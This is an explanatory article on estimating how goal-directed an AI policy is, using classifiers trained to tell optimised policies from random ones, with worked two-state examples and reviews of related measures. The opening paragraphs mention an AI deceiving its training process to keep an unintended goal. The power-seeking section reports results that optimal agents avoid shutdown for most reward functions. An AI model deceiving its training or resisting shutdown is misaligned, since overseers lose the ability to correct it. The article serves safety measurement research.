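# Using trained classifiers to estimate likelihood ratios for agency in AI policies

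## Policies, goals and likelihood ratios

Goal-directedness is how well the pursuit of a goal describes a system's behaviour. AI safety researchers have proposed several ways to measure it in AI systems. One uses a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort objects into two groups. The examples are policies, rules that determine how a system acts in each situation it can meet. Some come from a procedure that optimises goals and the rest from a procedure that does not. Under certain conditions, researchers can convert the classifier's output for a new policy into a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely one procedure is than the other to produce that policy.

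Researchers want to measure goal-directedness mostly because they worry about harm. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, argue that a very capable AI system could do catastrophic damage by pursuing a goal its developers never intended, for instance by deceiving its training process so that the goal survives. A system can do this only if it behaves coherently enough to pursue goals. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, expect a measure to help with evaluations of dangerous capabilities and with governance. They concede that it could also help someone build a more dangerous system, but judge that risk small. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured models' willingness to use the abilities they have and found most models less than fully goal-directed. It pointed out that this can be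 good, since many ethical principles depend on such restraint because the end does not justify every means.

When the evaluator knows the goal, the obvious method is to compare the system's behaviour with ideal behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes to a goal square and recorded what share of its steps were the best available. The share fell as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. This could happen because the model was less directed towards the goal or because it was less able to work out the route, and an evaluator cannot tell which from step counts alone. One maze contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong steps led towards it. Outside a maze, the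 evaluator often does not know what the goal might be, and Arghal and colleagues write that no established method exists for attributing goals to AI agents.

### A world with two states

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after an agent takes a given action in a given state. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each state (or to each transition). The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

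A very small example has two states, A and B. In either state the agent can stay or move to the other state, and both actions always succeed. Rewards can therefore attach to four state-action pairs: staying in A, moving from A, staying in B and moving from B.

A policy gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. It is deterministic if it always gives a single action in each state. The two-state world has only four deterministic policies, since there are two choices in A and two in B, but the number grows fast with the size of the world. Xu and Rivera's simplest experiments use ten states with four actions each, which allows 4¹⁰, or just over a million, deterministic policies.

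The value of a policy from a given starting state is the sum of the rewards the agent can expect, with the reward after one step multiplied by γ, the reward after two steps by γ², and so on. A reward of r at every step, starting at once, adds up to r/(1 − γ). Suppose that staying in A pays 0.5, staying in B pays 1, and moving pays nothing. With γ = 0.9 the four policies have these values:

| Action in A | Action in B | Value from A | Value from B |
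|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | 5 | 10 |
| stay | move | 5 | 4.5 |
| move | stay | 9 | 10 |
| move | move | 0 | 0 |

The best policy is to move in A and stay in B. An agent that starts in A gives up one reward of 0.5 to reach B, where it receives a reward of 1 at each step. The total from B is worth 10, which the one-step delay reduces to 9. An action is optimal in a state if no other action there leads to a higher value when the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines an optimal policy as one that gives positive probability only to optimal actions. At least one such policy always exists.

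Changing the discount factor can change which policy is optimal even if the rewards stay the same. Staying in A forever is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), and moving to B and staying there is worth γ/(1 − γ), so moving is better only if γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.3, the optimal policy is to stay in whichever state the agent is in. An observer who saw an agent stay in A could not tell whether it valued A highly or valued B highly but discounted future rewards heavily.

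### Every policy is optimal for some reward function

Every policy is optimal for some reward function, so being optimal for some reward function is not enough to make a policy goal-directed. Take any deterministic policy, and let the reward be 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy receives the maximum reward at every step, and any departure reduces its total. In the table above, the agent that moves back and forth between A and B forever receives no reward, but its policy becomes the unique optimum if the reward is 1 for each move and 0 for staying.

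*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an article from the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of a creature twitching on the ground, which perfectly maximises a utility function that is satisfied by exactly those twitches. Policies that choose at random are also optimal for some reward function. If every reward is zero, all policies have a value of zero, so none does better than another.

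The same fact is also a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) calls this task ill-posed because many reward functions, including the all-zero one, can explain the same behaviour. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), no single experiment can show that an agent's reward is not constant. Behaviour can't prove that the reward is constant either, because an agent with nothing to gain may do anything, including what an agent with a real preference would do.

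MacDermott and colleagues conclude that any measure of goal-directedness needs some defence against reward functions tailored to the policy under test. They let utility depend only on chosen variables that exclude the agent's actions. In the two-state world, for example, rewards could depend only on which state the agent is in. Moving back and forth between A and B is then optimal only if both states give the same reward, in which case every other policy is optimal too. Another defence is to penalise complicated utility functions.

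Some policies are optimal for a large share of all reward functions and others for a tiny share. Xu and Rivera therefore compare how probable a policy is if someone draws a reward function at random and then solves for a good policy with how probable it is if someone draws the actions themselves at random. They use the ratio of these two probabilities in place of a yes-or-no test that every policy passes.

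### Likelihood ratios and odds

A likelihood ratio compares two explanations of the same observation by dividing the observation's probability under one explanation by its probability under the other.

Suppose that one in five messages arriving in a mailbox is spam. The word "prize" appears in 6 per cent of spam messages and in 0.5 per cent of ordinary ones. For a message that contains the word, the likelihood ratio of spam against ordinary mail is 6/0.5 = 12. The prior odds of spam, before checking for the word, are 1 to 4. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 12 to 4, or 3 to 1, so the message is spam with a probability of 75 per cent. If only one message in a hundred is spam, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and the same likelihood ratio gives a probability of about 11 per cent. The probability of an explanation therefore depends on the prior odds as well as on the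 strength of the evidence, which the likelihood ratio measures.

Ratios from independent observations multiply, so their logarithms add, and evidence is often conveniently measured in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. One nat corresponds to a ratio of about 2.72. MacDermott and colleagues use this scale for a mouse that has cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The hypothesis that the mouse always goes to the cheese gives each correct turn a probability of 1, and the hypothesis that it turns at random gives it one half. A correct turn therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2, or 0.69 nats, and ten correct turns have a ratio of 1,024. If the mouse finds the cheese only 80 per cent of the time, the best hypothesis is that it goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, and the average evidence against random turning drops to 0.19 nats per turn.

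These calculations are easy because both hypotheses have explicit probabilities and the experimenter knows what the mouse might want. When the goal is unknown and the policy covers many states, the experimenter may be unable to calculate one or both of the probabilities.

### Classifiers and simulations

A probabilistic binary classifier takes a description of an object and returns a number between 0 and 1, which is its estimate of the probability that the object belongs to a particular one of two classes. For example, a spam filter's output of 0.8 means an estimated 80 per cent probability that the message is spam. The classifier may be a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of a few features into a number between 0 and 1, or it may be a large neural network. Training sets the adjustable numbers in either kind of classifier using examples whose class is known.

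Training needs a score for mistakes, called a loss, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. For each example, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9, 0.69 if it is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Training changes the adjustable numbers little by little to reduce the average loss.

This loss rewards accurate probabilities rather than extreme ones. If a hundred messages look identical to the classifier and 75 of them are spam, an output of 0.75 for every message gives an average loss of 0.56. Raising the output to 0.95 reduces the loss on the 75 spam messages but increases it so much on the other 25 that the average rises to 0.79. Lowering it to 0.5 gives an average of 0.69. No output gives a lower average loss than the true proportion, so a classifier trained only to sort examples can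 carry information about probabilities that nobody has calculated.

Physicists use this in simulation-based inference. They can simulate particle collisions or whole universes as often as their budget allows, but they cannot write down the likelihood, which is the probability of a particular outcome under given physical assumptions. Many hidden chains of events can end in the same measurement, and a formula would have to add up all of them. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, explain how to use a classifier instead. The physicist simulates data under two hypotheses, trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart, and recovers the likelihood ratio from its output without knowing either likelihood. Older methods, such as making histograms of simulated data, usually work only after someone has reduced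 the data to a few hand-picked quantities, which often throws information away.

Policies pose much the same difficulty. In a small world, a computer can easily draw a reward function and solve for an optimal policy. But finding the probability that this procedure produces a particular policy requires summing over all the reward functions for which that policy is optimal. Xu and Rivera consider direct enumeration intractable, and add that tiny changes in the rewards can matter a great deal. If two routes to a prize are equally good, any extra reward along one of them, however small, rules out half of the previously optimal policies.

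### The proposal

The method generates many policies by two processes. One optimises randomly drawn goals, and the other does so less or not at all. The method then trains a classifier to tell from a policy which process produced it. For any new policy, the classifier's output divided by one minus that output gives G, an estimate of the likelihood ratio of the more goal-directed process against the less goal-directed one.

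Xu and Rivera proposed this approach and tested it on small Markov decision processes, a simple taxi game and, with looser analogues of the two processes, fine-tuned language models. They cite earlier work on the underlying comparison by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, who in 2018 used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is an "agent" rather than a mere "device", but tested the method only in small grid worlds. The classifier is meant to make such a comparison practical in larger settings.

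It is disputed whether even an accurate, easily computed likelihood ratio would settle anything about agency. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively, and argue that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system it describes. They ask, for instance, whether a mouse that wants cheese tomorrow, or cheese only together with olives, counts as wanting cheese. They write that training a classifier on examples of goal-directed systems avoids having to define every goal, but relies on the hope that what the classifier learns will generalize to other systems. A trained classifier returns a number for any policy, including policies quite unlike its examples, so we still need to establish when that number is a valid likelihood ratio and which hypotheses it compares.

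## What the two policy-generating processes stand for

A likelihood ratio compares two specific hypotheses, so G has no meaning until someone specifies the two policy-generating processes it compares. Xu and Rivera define three such processes, any two of which give a version of G: uniform policy sampling (UPS), uniform reward sampling (URS) and uniform sparsity sampling (USS).

### Three ways to draw a policy

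UPS picks one of the available actions in each state with equal probability, independently of its choices in other states. If a world has n deterministic policies, UPS produces each with probability 1/n, which is 1/4 in the two-state world. Once the policy is complete, the system takes the same action every time it reaches a given state.

URS draws a reward for every transition, independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The exact range is unimportant, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal. A solver then finds an optimal policy, and if there are several, URS picks one at random.

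USS has the most steps. With an allowance for policies that fall a little short of the optimum, it runs as follows:

1. Choose the number k of transitions that will carry a reward.
2. Pick k transitions at random.
3. Draw a reward between −1 and 1 for each of them, and set all other rewards to zero or almost zero.
4. Choose a number ε that fixes how far the policy may fall short of the optimum.
5. Draw a policy that meets this standard.

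URS leaves out the first two steps and assigns a reward to every transition. UPS uses only the last step, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero.

Xu and Rivera use sparsity as a proxy for simplicity. A reward function with only a few rewards has a shorter description than one with many, and a convoluted reward function that merely copies a policy's behaviour needs many entries. They also expect policies from USS to be far-sighted, because an agent must often plan many steps ahead to reach a rare reward. How sparse the rewards are depends on how k is chosen. In their small worlds, they drew k uniformly between 1 and the total number of transitions, so on average about half the transitions had a reward. In the taxi game, only 1 per cent of states had one.

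The allowance ε is needed because no real system is exactly optimal for any reward function of interest. Xu and Rivera define it in two ways. Either the policy's expected reward is within ε of the best possible, or the policy is "ε-greedy", meaning it takes an optimal action except with probability ε. The two definitions can treat the same policy differently. With the rewards in the earlier table of values, always staying earns 79 per cent of the maximum, averaged over the two starting states, so a process that accepted any policy within 25 per cent of the maximum could produce it. An ε-greedy process with a small ε would almost never behave that way, because always staying is the wrong action every time the agent is in A.

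For a policy π, the versions of G are

G(URS : UPS) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)

G(USS : UPS) = P(π | USS) / P(π | UPS)

G(USS : URS) = P(π | USS) / P(π | URS)

The first version measures how much more often a policy comes from optimising goals than from chance. The last version measures whether the goals are likely to be sparse, given that the policy comes from optimisation. Multiplying the first by the last gives G(USS : UPS), because P(π | URS) cancels.

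G ranges from 0 to infinity, and a value of 1 means that both processes are equally likely to produce the policy. When a process is compared against UPS, G is the policy's probability under that process multiplied by the number of deterministic policies. G therefore averages 1 over all deterministic policies, so some policies can score above 1 only if others score below it.

### Why optimal policies differ from random ones

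Optimal policies generally don't look random even when the rewards are drawn at random, because a policy's actions have to be consistent with one another to be optimal. For example, staying put in one state makes sense only if the agent can't reach something better from there.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves several results about what optimal policies have in common when rewards depend on states. In the basic argument, an agent at a fork can go left or right, and the right branch contains a copy of everything on the left, plus something more. Whenever a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes right the better choice. So at least as many reward functions favour right as left. In the paper, "most reward functions" means most ways of distributing the same rewards among the states.

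*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, he runs into a ghost and dies, and if he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Two of the six possible orders make death the best outcome and four make one of the fruits best, so an agent with randomly assigned utilities goes right two thirds of the time. It doesn't need any special preference for survival, because staying alive leaves it more outcomes to choose from.

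Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the reward an optimal agent can expect from that state onward, averaged over many reward functions and scaled to a single step. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state that lets the agent choose between two states to stay in, each at most one step away, has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Both states of the two-state world have this power.

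They also proved that agents maximising their long-run average reward tend not to settle in any particular state if they can reach at least two others where they could settle. An agent may still pass through the state. For example, a robot may cross the centre of a room, but for most reward functions it will not stay there for good. If shutdown is a state with no exit, an agent cannot pass through it, so for most reward functions the agent avoids shutdown altogether.

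These results suggest that optimal policies contain few self-loops, which are actions that leave the agent where it is. Suppose a world has ten states with four actions in each, one of which is a self-loop. A policy from UPS then has 2.5 self-loops on average. If the agent can get from any state to any other and values distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones, an optimal policy has at most one self-loop. The agent should go to the most rewarding cycle and stay there, and any other self-loop would trap it somewhere worse.

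Xu and Rivera found the expected pattern in their ten-state worlds. Self-loops were the most useful feature for telling USS from UPS, and policies with fewer of them were more likely to come from USS or URS. The second most useful feature was the number of states directly reachable from those the policy visits, which tended to be higher for optimised policies. The difference largely disappeared when they made the worlds less regular by randomising the transition probabilities. They drew 10,000 reward functions and solved each one, and no policy came up more than three times. How far G can depart from 1 therefore depends on the environment's structure as well as the system under test.

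The Pac-Man example also shows that a tendency to keep options open need not come from optimisation. Turner and Tadepalli point out that a chooser that ignores utilities and picks one of the three outcomes at random also survives two thirds of the time. More generally, they call a decision procedure retargetable if, for each setting of its parameters that leads to the smaller set of outcomes, some rearrangement of the parameters leads to the larger set. A procedure that always goes left isn't retargetable, but any procedure that is retargetable favours the larger set for most parameter settings, whether or not it maximises anything.

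Unlike the random chooser of outcomes, UPS randomises over actions. It sends Pac-Man left to his death half the time and to each fruit a quarter of the time, whereas URS leads to each outcome a third of the time. G is therefore 2/3 for death and 4/3 for each fruit. If the less goal-directed process picked outcomes at random instead, every ratio would be 1. A score above 1 against UPS is therefore evidence that something selected outcomes rather than actions, but in this example it can't be used to tell whether a utility function was involved.

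### Exact ratios in the two-state world

The two-state world is small enough to calculate G without a classifier. It has four deterministic policies, each with probability 1/4 under UPS: go to A and stay there, go to B and stay there, always move, and always stay.

Suppose first that each state has its own reward, drawn independently from a continuous distribution. The two rewards are almost never equal, so one state is better than the other. For any discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the only optimal policy is to go to the better state and stay. Each state is equally likely to be the better one, so each of the two "go and stay" policies has a probability of 1/2 under URS and a G of 2. The other two policies have a G of 0. An agent that always moves, for example, spends half its time in the worse state. Turner and colleagues observe that in larger worlds too, when rewards depend only on states,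 alternating between two states in which the agent could stay is never strictly better than settling in one of them.

Now suppose each of the four transitions has its own reward, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. This range gives the same optimal policies as −1 to 1 and simplifies the arithmetic. If γ is close to 1, the best policy depends almost entirely on the long-run average reward per step. The agent can stay in A forever, stay in B forever, or move back and forth forever and earn the average m of the two moving rewards. Moving is best if m exceeds both staying rewards, which for a given m happens with probability m². The average of m² is the square of its mean plus its variance, or 1/4 + 1/24 = 7/24. Dividing by 1/4 gives a G of 7/6 for "always move".

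The two "go and stay" policies split the remaining probability of 17/24 equally, so each has a probability of 17/48 and a G of 17/12. "Always stay" has a G of 0 in the limit, because it is optimal only if the rewards for staying are practically the same in both states. Otherwise an agent in the state with the lower reward would do better to leave.

With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. In each state the agent compares one staying reward with one moving reward, and each is higher half the time. All four policies then have a probability of 1/4 under URS and a G of 1. The discount factor of 0.9 that Xu and Rivera used in their small worlds gives results close to the far-sighted ones:

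| Policy | Rewards on states | Rewards on transitions, γ = 0 | Rewards on transitions, γ = 0.9 | Rewards on transitions, γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go to A and stay | 2 | 1 | 1.36 | 17/12 ≈ 1.42 |
| go to B and stay | 2 | 1 | 1.36 | 17/12 ≈ 1.42 |
| always move | 0 | 1 | 1.17 | 7/6 ≈ 1.17 |
| always stay | 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0 |

"Always move" gets the lowest possible score if goals are about where to be, and a score slightly above chance if goals can also be about what to do. The policy is the same in both columns. The scores differ because G measures how well a policy fits a particular population of goals, which the evaluator chooses by setting a reward distribution and a discount factor.

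The column for γ = 0 describes an agent that optimises its rewards perfectly but looks only one step ahead. In this world it produces each of the four policies exactly as often as UPS does, so no classifier could tell the two apart. If an evaluator assumes that γ is near 1 and scores the policies of a greedy agent with randomly drawn rewards, their average G is exactly 1, the same as for random policies. Xu and Rivera's loose argument that short-sighted policies will tend to have low scores therefore doesn't hold here. They reason that any such policy is only one of many that take the same action in a given state.

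Sparse rewards change the ranking again. In the sparsest case of USS, only one transition has a reward, and ties are settled at random. A positive reward for moving, in either direction, makes "always move" optimal. A positive reward for staying in a state makes it optimal to go there and stay. A negative reward rules out one action and leaves two policies tied. Overall, "always move" has a probability of 3/8, each "go and stay" policy 1/4, and "always stay" 1/8. With γ = 0.9, G(USS : URS) is then about 1.3 for "always move", 0.7 for the "go and stay" policies and 4.3 for "always stay". "Always stay" has the highest score for USS against URS, although it has the lowest for URS against UPS, because it avoids a single penalized move but is hardly ever optimal when every transition has a reward.

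URS also assumes that an agent pursuing the goal knows how the world works, since the solver has the true transition probabilities. An agent that wants to be in A but wrongly believes it can't leave B will stay wherever it starts. With rewards on states, it gets a G of 0, even though it pursues its goal as well as its beliefs allow. Arghal and colleagues treat this as a general weakness of behavioural measures and assess an agent's choices against both its internal beliefs and the facts.

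URS represents an ideal planner with an arbitrary goal, not the way developers train AI systems. Turner and Tadepalli note that training on a reward function adjusts a network's behaviour without ensuring that the network will optimise that reward in new situations. G is meant to help determine whether a trained network resembles an ideal planner.

### Agents and devices

An earlier paper, *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), calculates both likelihoods directly. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system mechanically, by how it responds to its inputs, and taking the "intentional stance", which explains it by its beliefs and desires. A falling stone is easier to predict from physics than from a wish to reach the ground, because the wish would not explain the shape of its path. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either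 way. The neural network that picks moves for the Go program AlphaGo is purely reactive, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

Orseau and colleagues turn each style of explanation into a mixture, a weighted average of many specific hypotheses. The device mixture M_d averages over rules that map inputs to outputs:

M_d(actions) = Σ w_d × P(actions | device d)

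The agent mixture M_g averages in the same way over utility functions, with weights w_u, and for each one uses the probability that an approximately optimal agent would take the observed actions. With equal prior probabilities for the two mixtures, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Dividing this probability by one minus itself gives M_g / M_d, a likelihood ratio of the same form as G.

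The method was tested on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's action depends only on what is directly in front of it and on its last move. Six kinds of cell and four moves make 24 possible contexts, and a rule assigns one of four actions to each, so there are about 280 trillion deterministic rules. The mixture of devices also includes noisy versions of these rules. There are four possible agents, one for each balloon, and each takes a best step towards its balloon except with probability ε. The calculation averages over all values of ε, so nobody has to decide in advance how competent an agent must be.

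Both averages have exact formulas, which show why certain behaviour is likely under one explanation and unlikely under the other. If a device meets the same context six times and always responds in the same way, its responses have a likelihood of 1/84, compared with 1/4,096 under random choice among four actions. Under the hypothesis that the triangle wants a particular balloon, a perfect run of T steps with a single best action at each has a likelihood of 1/(T + 1). The negative log-likelihood of the run therefore grows only logarithmically with T, whereas under random choice it would grow by 1.39 nats per step.

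Orseau and colleagues report the negative logarithm of each likelihood, so a lower number means a better explanation:

| Trajectory | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| reaches the blue balloon by a slow route | 83.5 | 72.0 |

Running in circles is more than 250 million times as likely under the device mixture as under the agent mixture. Going straight to the magenta balloon is about 940 times as likely under the agent mixture. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but it still counted as an agent because a simple reactive rule would have had great difficulty getting there.

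In another trajectory, the triangle first headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An agent mixture with fixed goals explained this worse than the device mixture did, at 92.1 nats against 64.5. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goal occasionally, the agent mixture's figure fell to 30.3 nats, so it now explained the trajectory better than the device mixture. The result depended on which kinds of agent the mixture contained, much as G for "always move" depends on which kinds of reward URS can draw.

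The choice of devices matters just as much. In principle, the device mixture could include every computable rule, each weighted by the length of its shortest program. But such a program can contain a planner with a goal, so any agent could then be described as a device by adding a fixed amount of program length. Orseau and colleagues suggest also taking computing time into account, which greatly weakens this effect. In their experiments, they avoid it by keeping the devices simple.

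Xu and Rivera describe UPS as a rough approximation of the original device mixture, which they call more elegant. The device mixture represents simple mechanisms, so it offers a good explanation without goals for a system that runs in circles or follows walls. UPS represents the absence of any pattern between states. A high G against UPS therefore means that the policy fits the pursuit of goals better than it fits chance, but a simple mechanism might explain it better than either.

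### Averaging over goals or choosing the best one

URS and the agent mixture both average over goals, whereas MacDermott and colleagues look for the single goal that fits best. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, starts with a candidate utility function. For each attainable level of expected utility, it takes the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. In a single decision, such a policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β represents competence. At β = 0 the choice is completely random, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain.

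The score for this utility function is the number of nats by which the best of these policies outperforms a uniform guess at predicting the system's actions:

MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(action) − ln(1/number of actions) ) ]

The expectation is over the situations the system itself gets into, and the sum is over its decisions. If the goal is unknown, the measure is the highest score that any utility function in a chosen class achieves. A system that acts uniformly at random scores 0, and each decision can add at most the logarithm of the number of available actions, which is 0.69 nats for two actions. A system with a negative β pursues the opposite of the utility function and counts as equally goal-directed.

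The choice between averaging and maximising can matter more when there are more goals. With four equally weighted balloons, the average likelihood is never less than a quarter of the highest, so the two approaches differ by at most 1.39 nats. URS draws from a continuous range of reward functions, so a policy can fit a few of them perfectly while its average likelihood stays at or near zero.

"Always stay" is a policy of this kind. Its G, averaged over random rewards on transitions with γ near 1, is 0. But if utility can depend on actions, a utility function tailored to the policy gives it the maximum of 0.69 nats per decision. Such a function exists for every deterministic policy, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

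If each state instead has a fixed utility and actions have none, the score of "always stay" depends on where the system starts, even though the policy is the same. If the system is equally likely to start in A or B, a preference for A predicts the behaviour in A and mispredicts it in B to the same degree, so no value of β does better than guessing and the score is 0. If the system always starts in A, it never visits B, so a preference for A explains all its behaviour and the score is at its maximum. G also counts what the system would have done in B, so it stays at 0 wherever the system starts.

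The best-fitting goal can also be narrower than the one the designers intended. MacDermott and colleagues measured optimal policies in a windy grid world where an agent must reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the region, the score with respect to the true reward fell, because more policies did well by that reward and success became weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The score for an unknown utility function stayed high, since the optimal policy headed for the nearest squares of the region and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it well.

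The researcher Vanessa Kosoy also takes the best-fitting goal but penalises its complexity. As Xu and Rivera summarise her definition, one takes the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well as the given one by some utility function, then subtracts the complexity of that utility function and of the model of the environment. The score is the highest value of this difference. It is high when a short description of a goal can replace a long description of behaviour. A random lookup table scores near zero, because any utility function that picks it out is about as complicated as the table. "Always stay" also gets a low score, because its own description is already short. The definition requires a search over all utility functions and universal computers, so nobody can calculate the score in practice.

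### Whether such a score can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because some situations provide no evidence of it. If a maze contains no cheese, all routes are equally good, and a mouse searching for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering about. The same is true if the mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it turns. Whether it counts as goal-directed then depends on how the modeller describes its options and what they affect.

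A more general difficulty is how finely to specify a goal. A player who wants to win a tennis match behaves much like one who wants to win it by a certain margin. For any goal that consists of several conditions, there is a similar goal with one more condition, and observers would need precise definitions to tell the two apart. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can supply such definitions outside toy examples.

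They also object to modelling one agent at a time. If two mice compete for a piece of cheese, each has to anticipate the other, and a mouse that walks away may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Game theory can handle simple cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. URS makes the same simplification by solving for a single agent in a world with fixed transition probabilities.

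Under the intentional stance, attributing a goal to a system is justified whenever it helps to predict the system, so several attributions can be equally valid at once. Rajcic and Søgaard therefore regard every score as relative to a modelling framework. Orseau and colleagues would probably not disagree, since they call their result a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

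Much of this criticism does not affect the likelihood ratio itself. Once the world, the reward distribution, the discount factor and the rule for ties are fixed, the probability that URS produces a given policy is a mathematical fact. Anyone who does the calculation for the two-state world with rewards on transitions and γ near 1 will get 17/12, whatever they think about agency. G also gives the right result for the black hole, where every action leads to the same place. If rewards depend only on states, all policies are optimal, URS picks among them at random, and G is 1, which is correct because the behaviour is no evidence either way. Since URS averages over goals, nobody has to decide whether the mouse wants cheese in general or only this cheese.

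The evaluator faces the problem of description again, however, when setting up the world. Suppose the evaluator lists two ways of staying in the two-state world, such as standing and sitting, while rewards still depend only on the state. UPS now selects a staying action two thirds of the time, so the probability that a sampled policy goes to A and stays there drops from 1/4 to 2/9. Under URS that probability is still 1/2, so G rises from 2 to 2.25 although the system moves between the states exactly as before. Both values of G are correct for the processes they compare, and no calculation can determine which list of actions is right. Rajcic and Søgaard would accept measures of goal-directedness as practical tools if users state such assumptions openly and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

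## How a classifier's output becomes a likelihood ratio

A ten-state world has about a million policies, so counting 10,000 draws from each process would miss most of them. A classifier instead learns what the policies from each process have in common, so it can return an output for a policy that was never drawn. A short calculation turns that output into a likelihood ratio.

### From a proportion to a ratio

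Suppose someone builds a training set by tossing a fair coin for each example, drawing a policy from URS on heads and from UPS on tails. Let p₁ be the probability that URS produces a particular policy, and p₀ the probability that UPS produces it. With N draws from each process, the policy turns up about N × p₁ times from URS and N × p₀ times from UPS. The share of its appearances that come from URS is therefore

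d = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀)

A classifier trained with the cross-entropy loss should return exactly this share. If a proportion q of a set of identical examples comes from URS and the classifier outputs f for them, the average loss is −q ln f − (1 − q) ln(1 − f). Its slope in f is (f − q) / (f(1 − f)), which is negative when f is below q and positive when f is above it. The loss is therefore lowest at f = q, which for this policy is d.

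Since 1 − d = p₀ / (p₁ + p₀), dividing d by 1 − d cancels the sum and leaves

d / (1 − d) = p₁ / p₀ = G(URS : UPS)

A classifier output of d corresponds to a likelihood ratio of d / (1 − d), so an output of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1, 0.8 gives 4, and 0.99 gives 99. Xu and Rivera derive the same formula from Bayes' rule. Rizvi, Pettee and Nachman (2023), in *Learning Likelihood Ratios with Neural Network Classifiers*, call it the likelihood ratio trick and note that particle physicists use it often. If one process supplies more examples than the other, d / (1 − d) also includes the ratio of the two example counts, and the evaluator has to divide it out.

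For the two-state world with rewards on transitions and γ near 1, the ideal outputs are:

| Policy | Probability under URS | Probability under UPS | Ideal output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go to A and stay | 17/48 | 12/48 | 17/29 ≈ 0.59 | 17/12 |
| go to B and stay | 17/48 | 12/48 | 17/29 ≈ 0.59 | 17/12 |
| always move | 14/48 | 12/48 | 7/13 ≈ 0.54 | 7/6 |
| always stay | 0 | 12/48 | 0 | 0 |

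A commenter on *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (Xu, Ngo and Soto, 2024), a blog post that preceded Xu and Rivera's paper, objected that "always move" fits no goal in the distant future, because moving out of A implies that B is worth more and moving out of B implies the opposite. A classifier can't settle such an objection, because it estimates the likelihood ratio between whichever two processes generated its training examples.

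### What the calculation requires

The formula applies to a classifier that returns d. Whether a trained classifier returns d depends on the loss, the classifier, the training set and how the evaluator describes policies.

The loss must have its minimum at the true probability or at a known function of it. Rizvi and colleagues give a general rule. If the loss for an output f is −A(f) on examples from URS and −B(f) on examples from UPS, the best output satisfies

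−B′(f) / A′(f) = p₁ / p₀

where A′ and B′ are the derivatives of A and B. For the cross-entropy loss, A(f) is ln f and B(f) is ln(1 − f), so the left side is f / (1 − f). Squared error gives the same expression. Two other losses in the paper have the ratio itself as their best output and need no conversion. Using the wrong conversion gives wrong ratios with no sign of trouble. If training penalises the cube of the error instead of its square, for instance, the left side becomes the square of f / (1 − f), and an output of 0.75 stands for a ratio of 9 instead of 3.

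Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe (2016) point out in *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* that the zero-one loss, which counts mistakes, doesn't work for estimating likelihood ratios. It depends only on which side of one half the output falls, so a classifier that minimises it can give "always move" and "go to A and stay" the same label, although their ratios differ.

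Even a loss with the right minimum can work badly in practice. Rizvi and colleagues trained networks to separate samples from two normal distributions with a variance of 1 and means of 0.1 and −0.1, for which the exact ratio is easy to calculate. One of their losses needs a positive output. The average error in the ratio was 0.68 when the network's last step squared a number to make it positive, but 0.0075 when it took an exponential instead.

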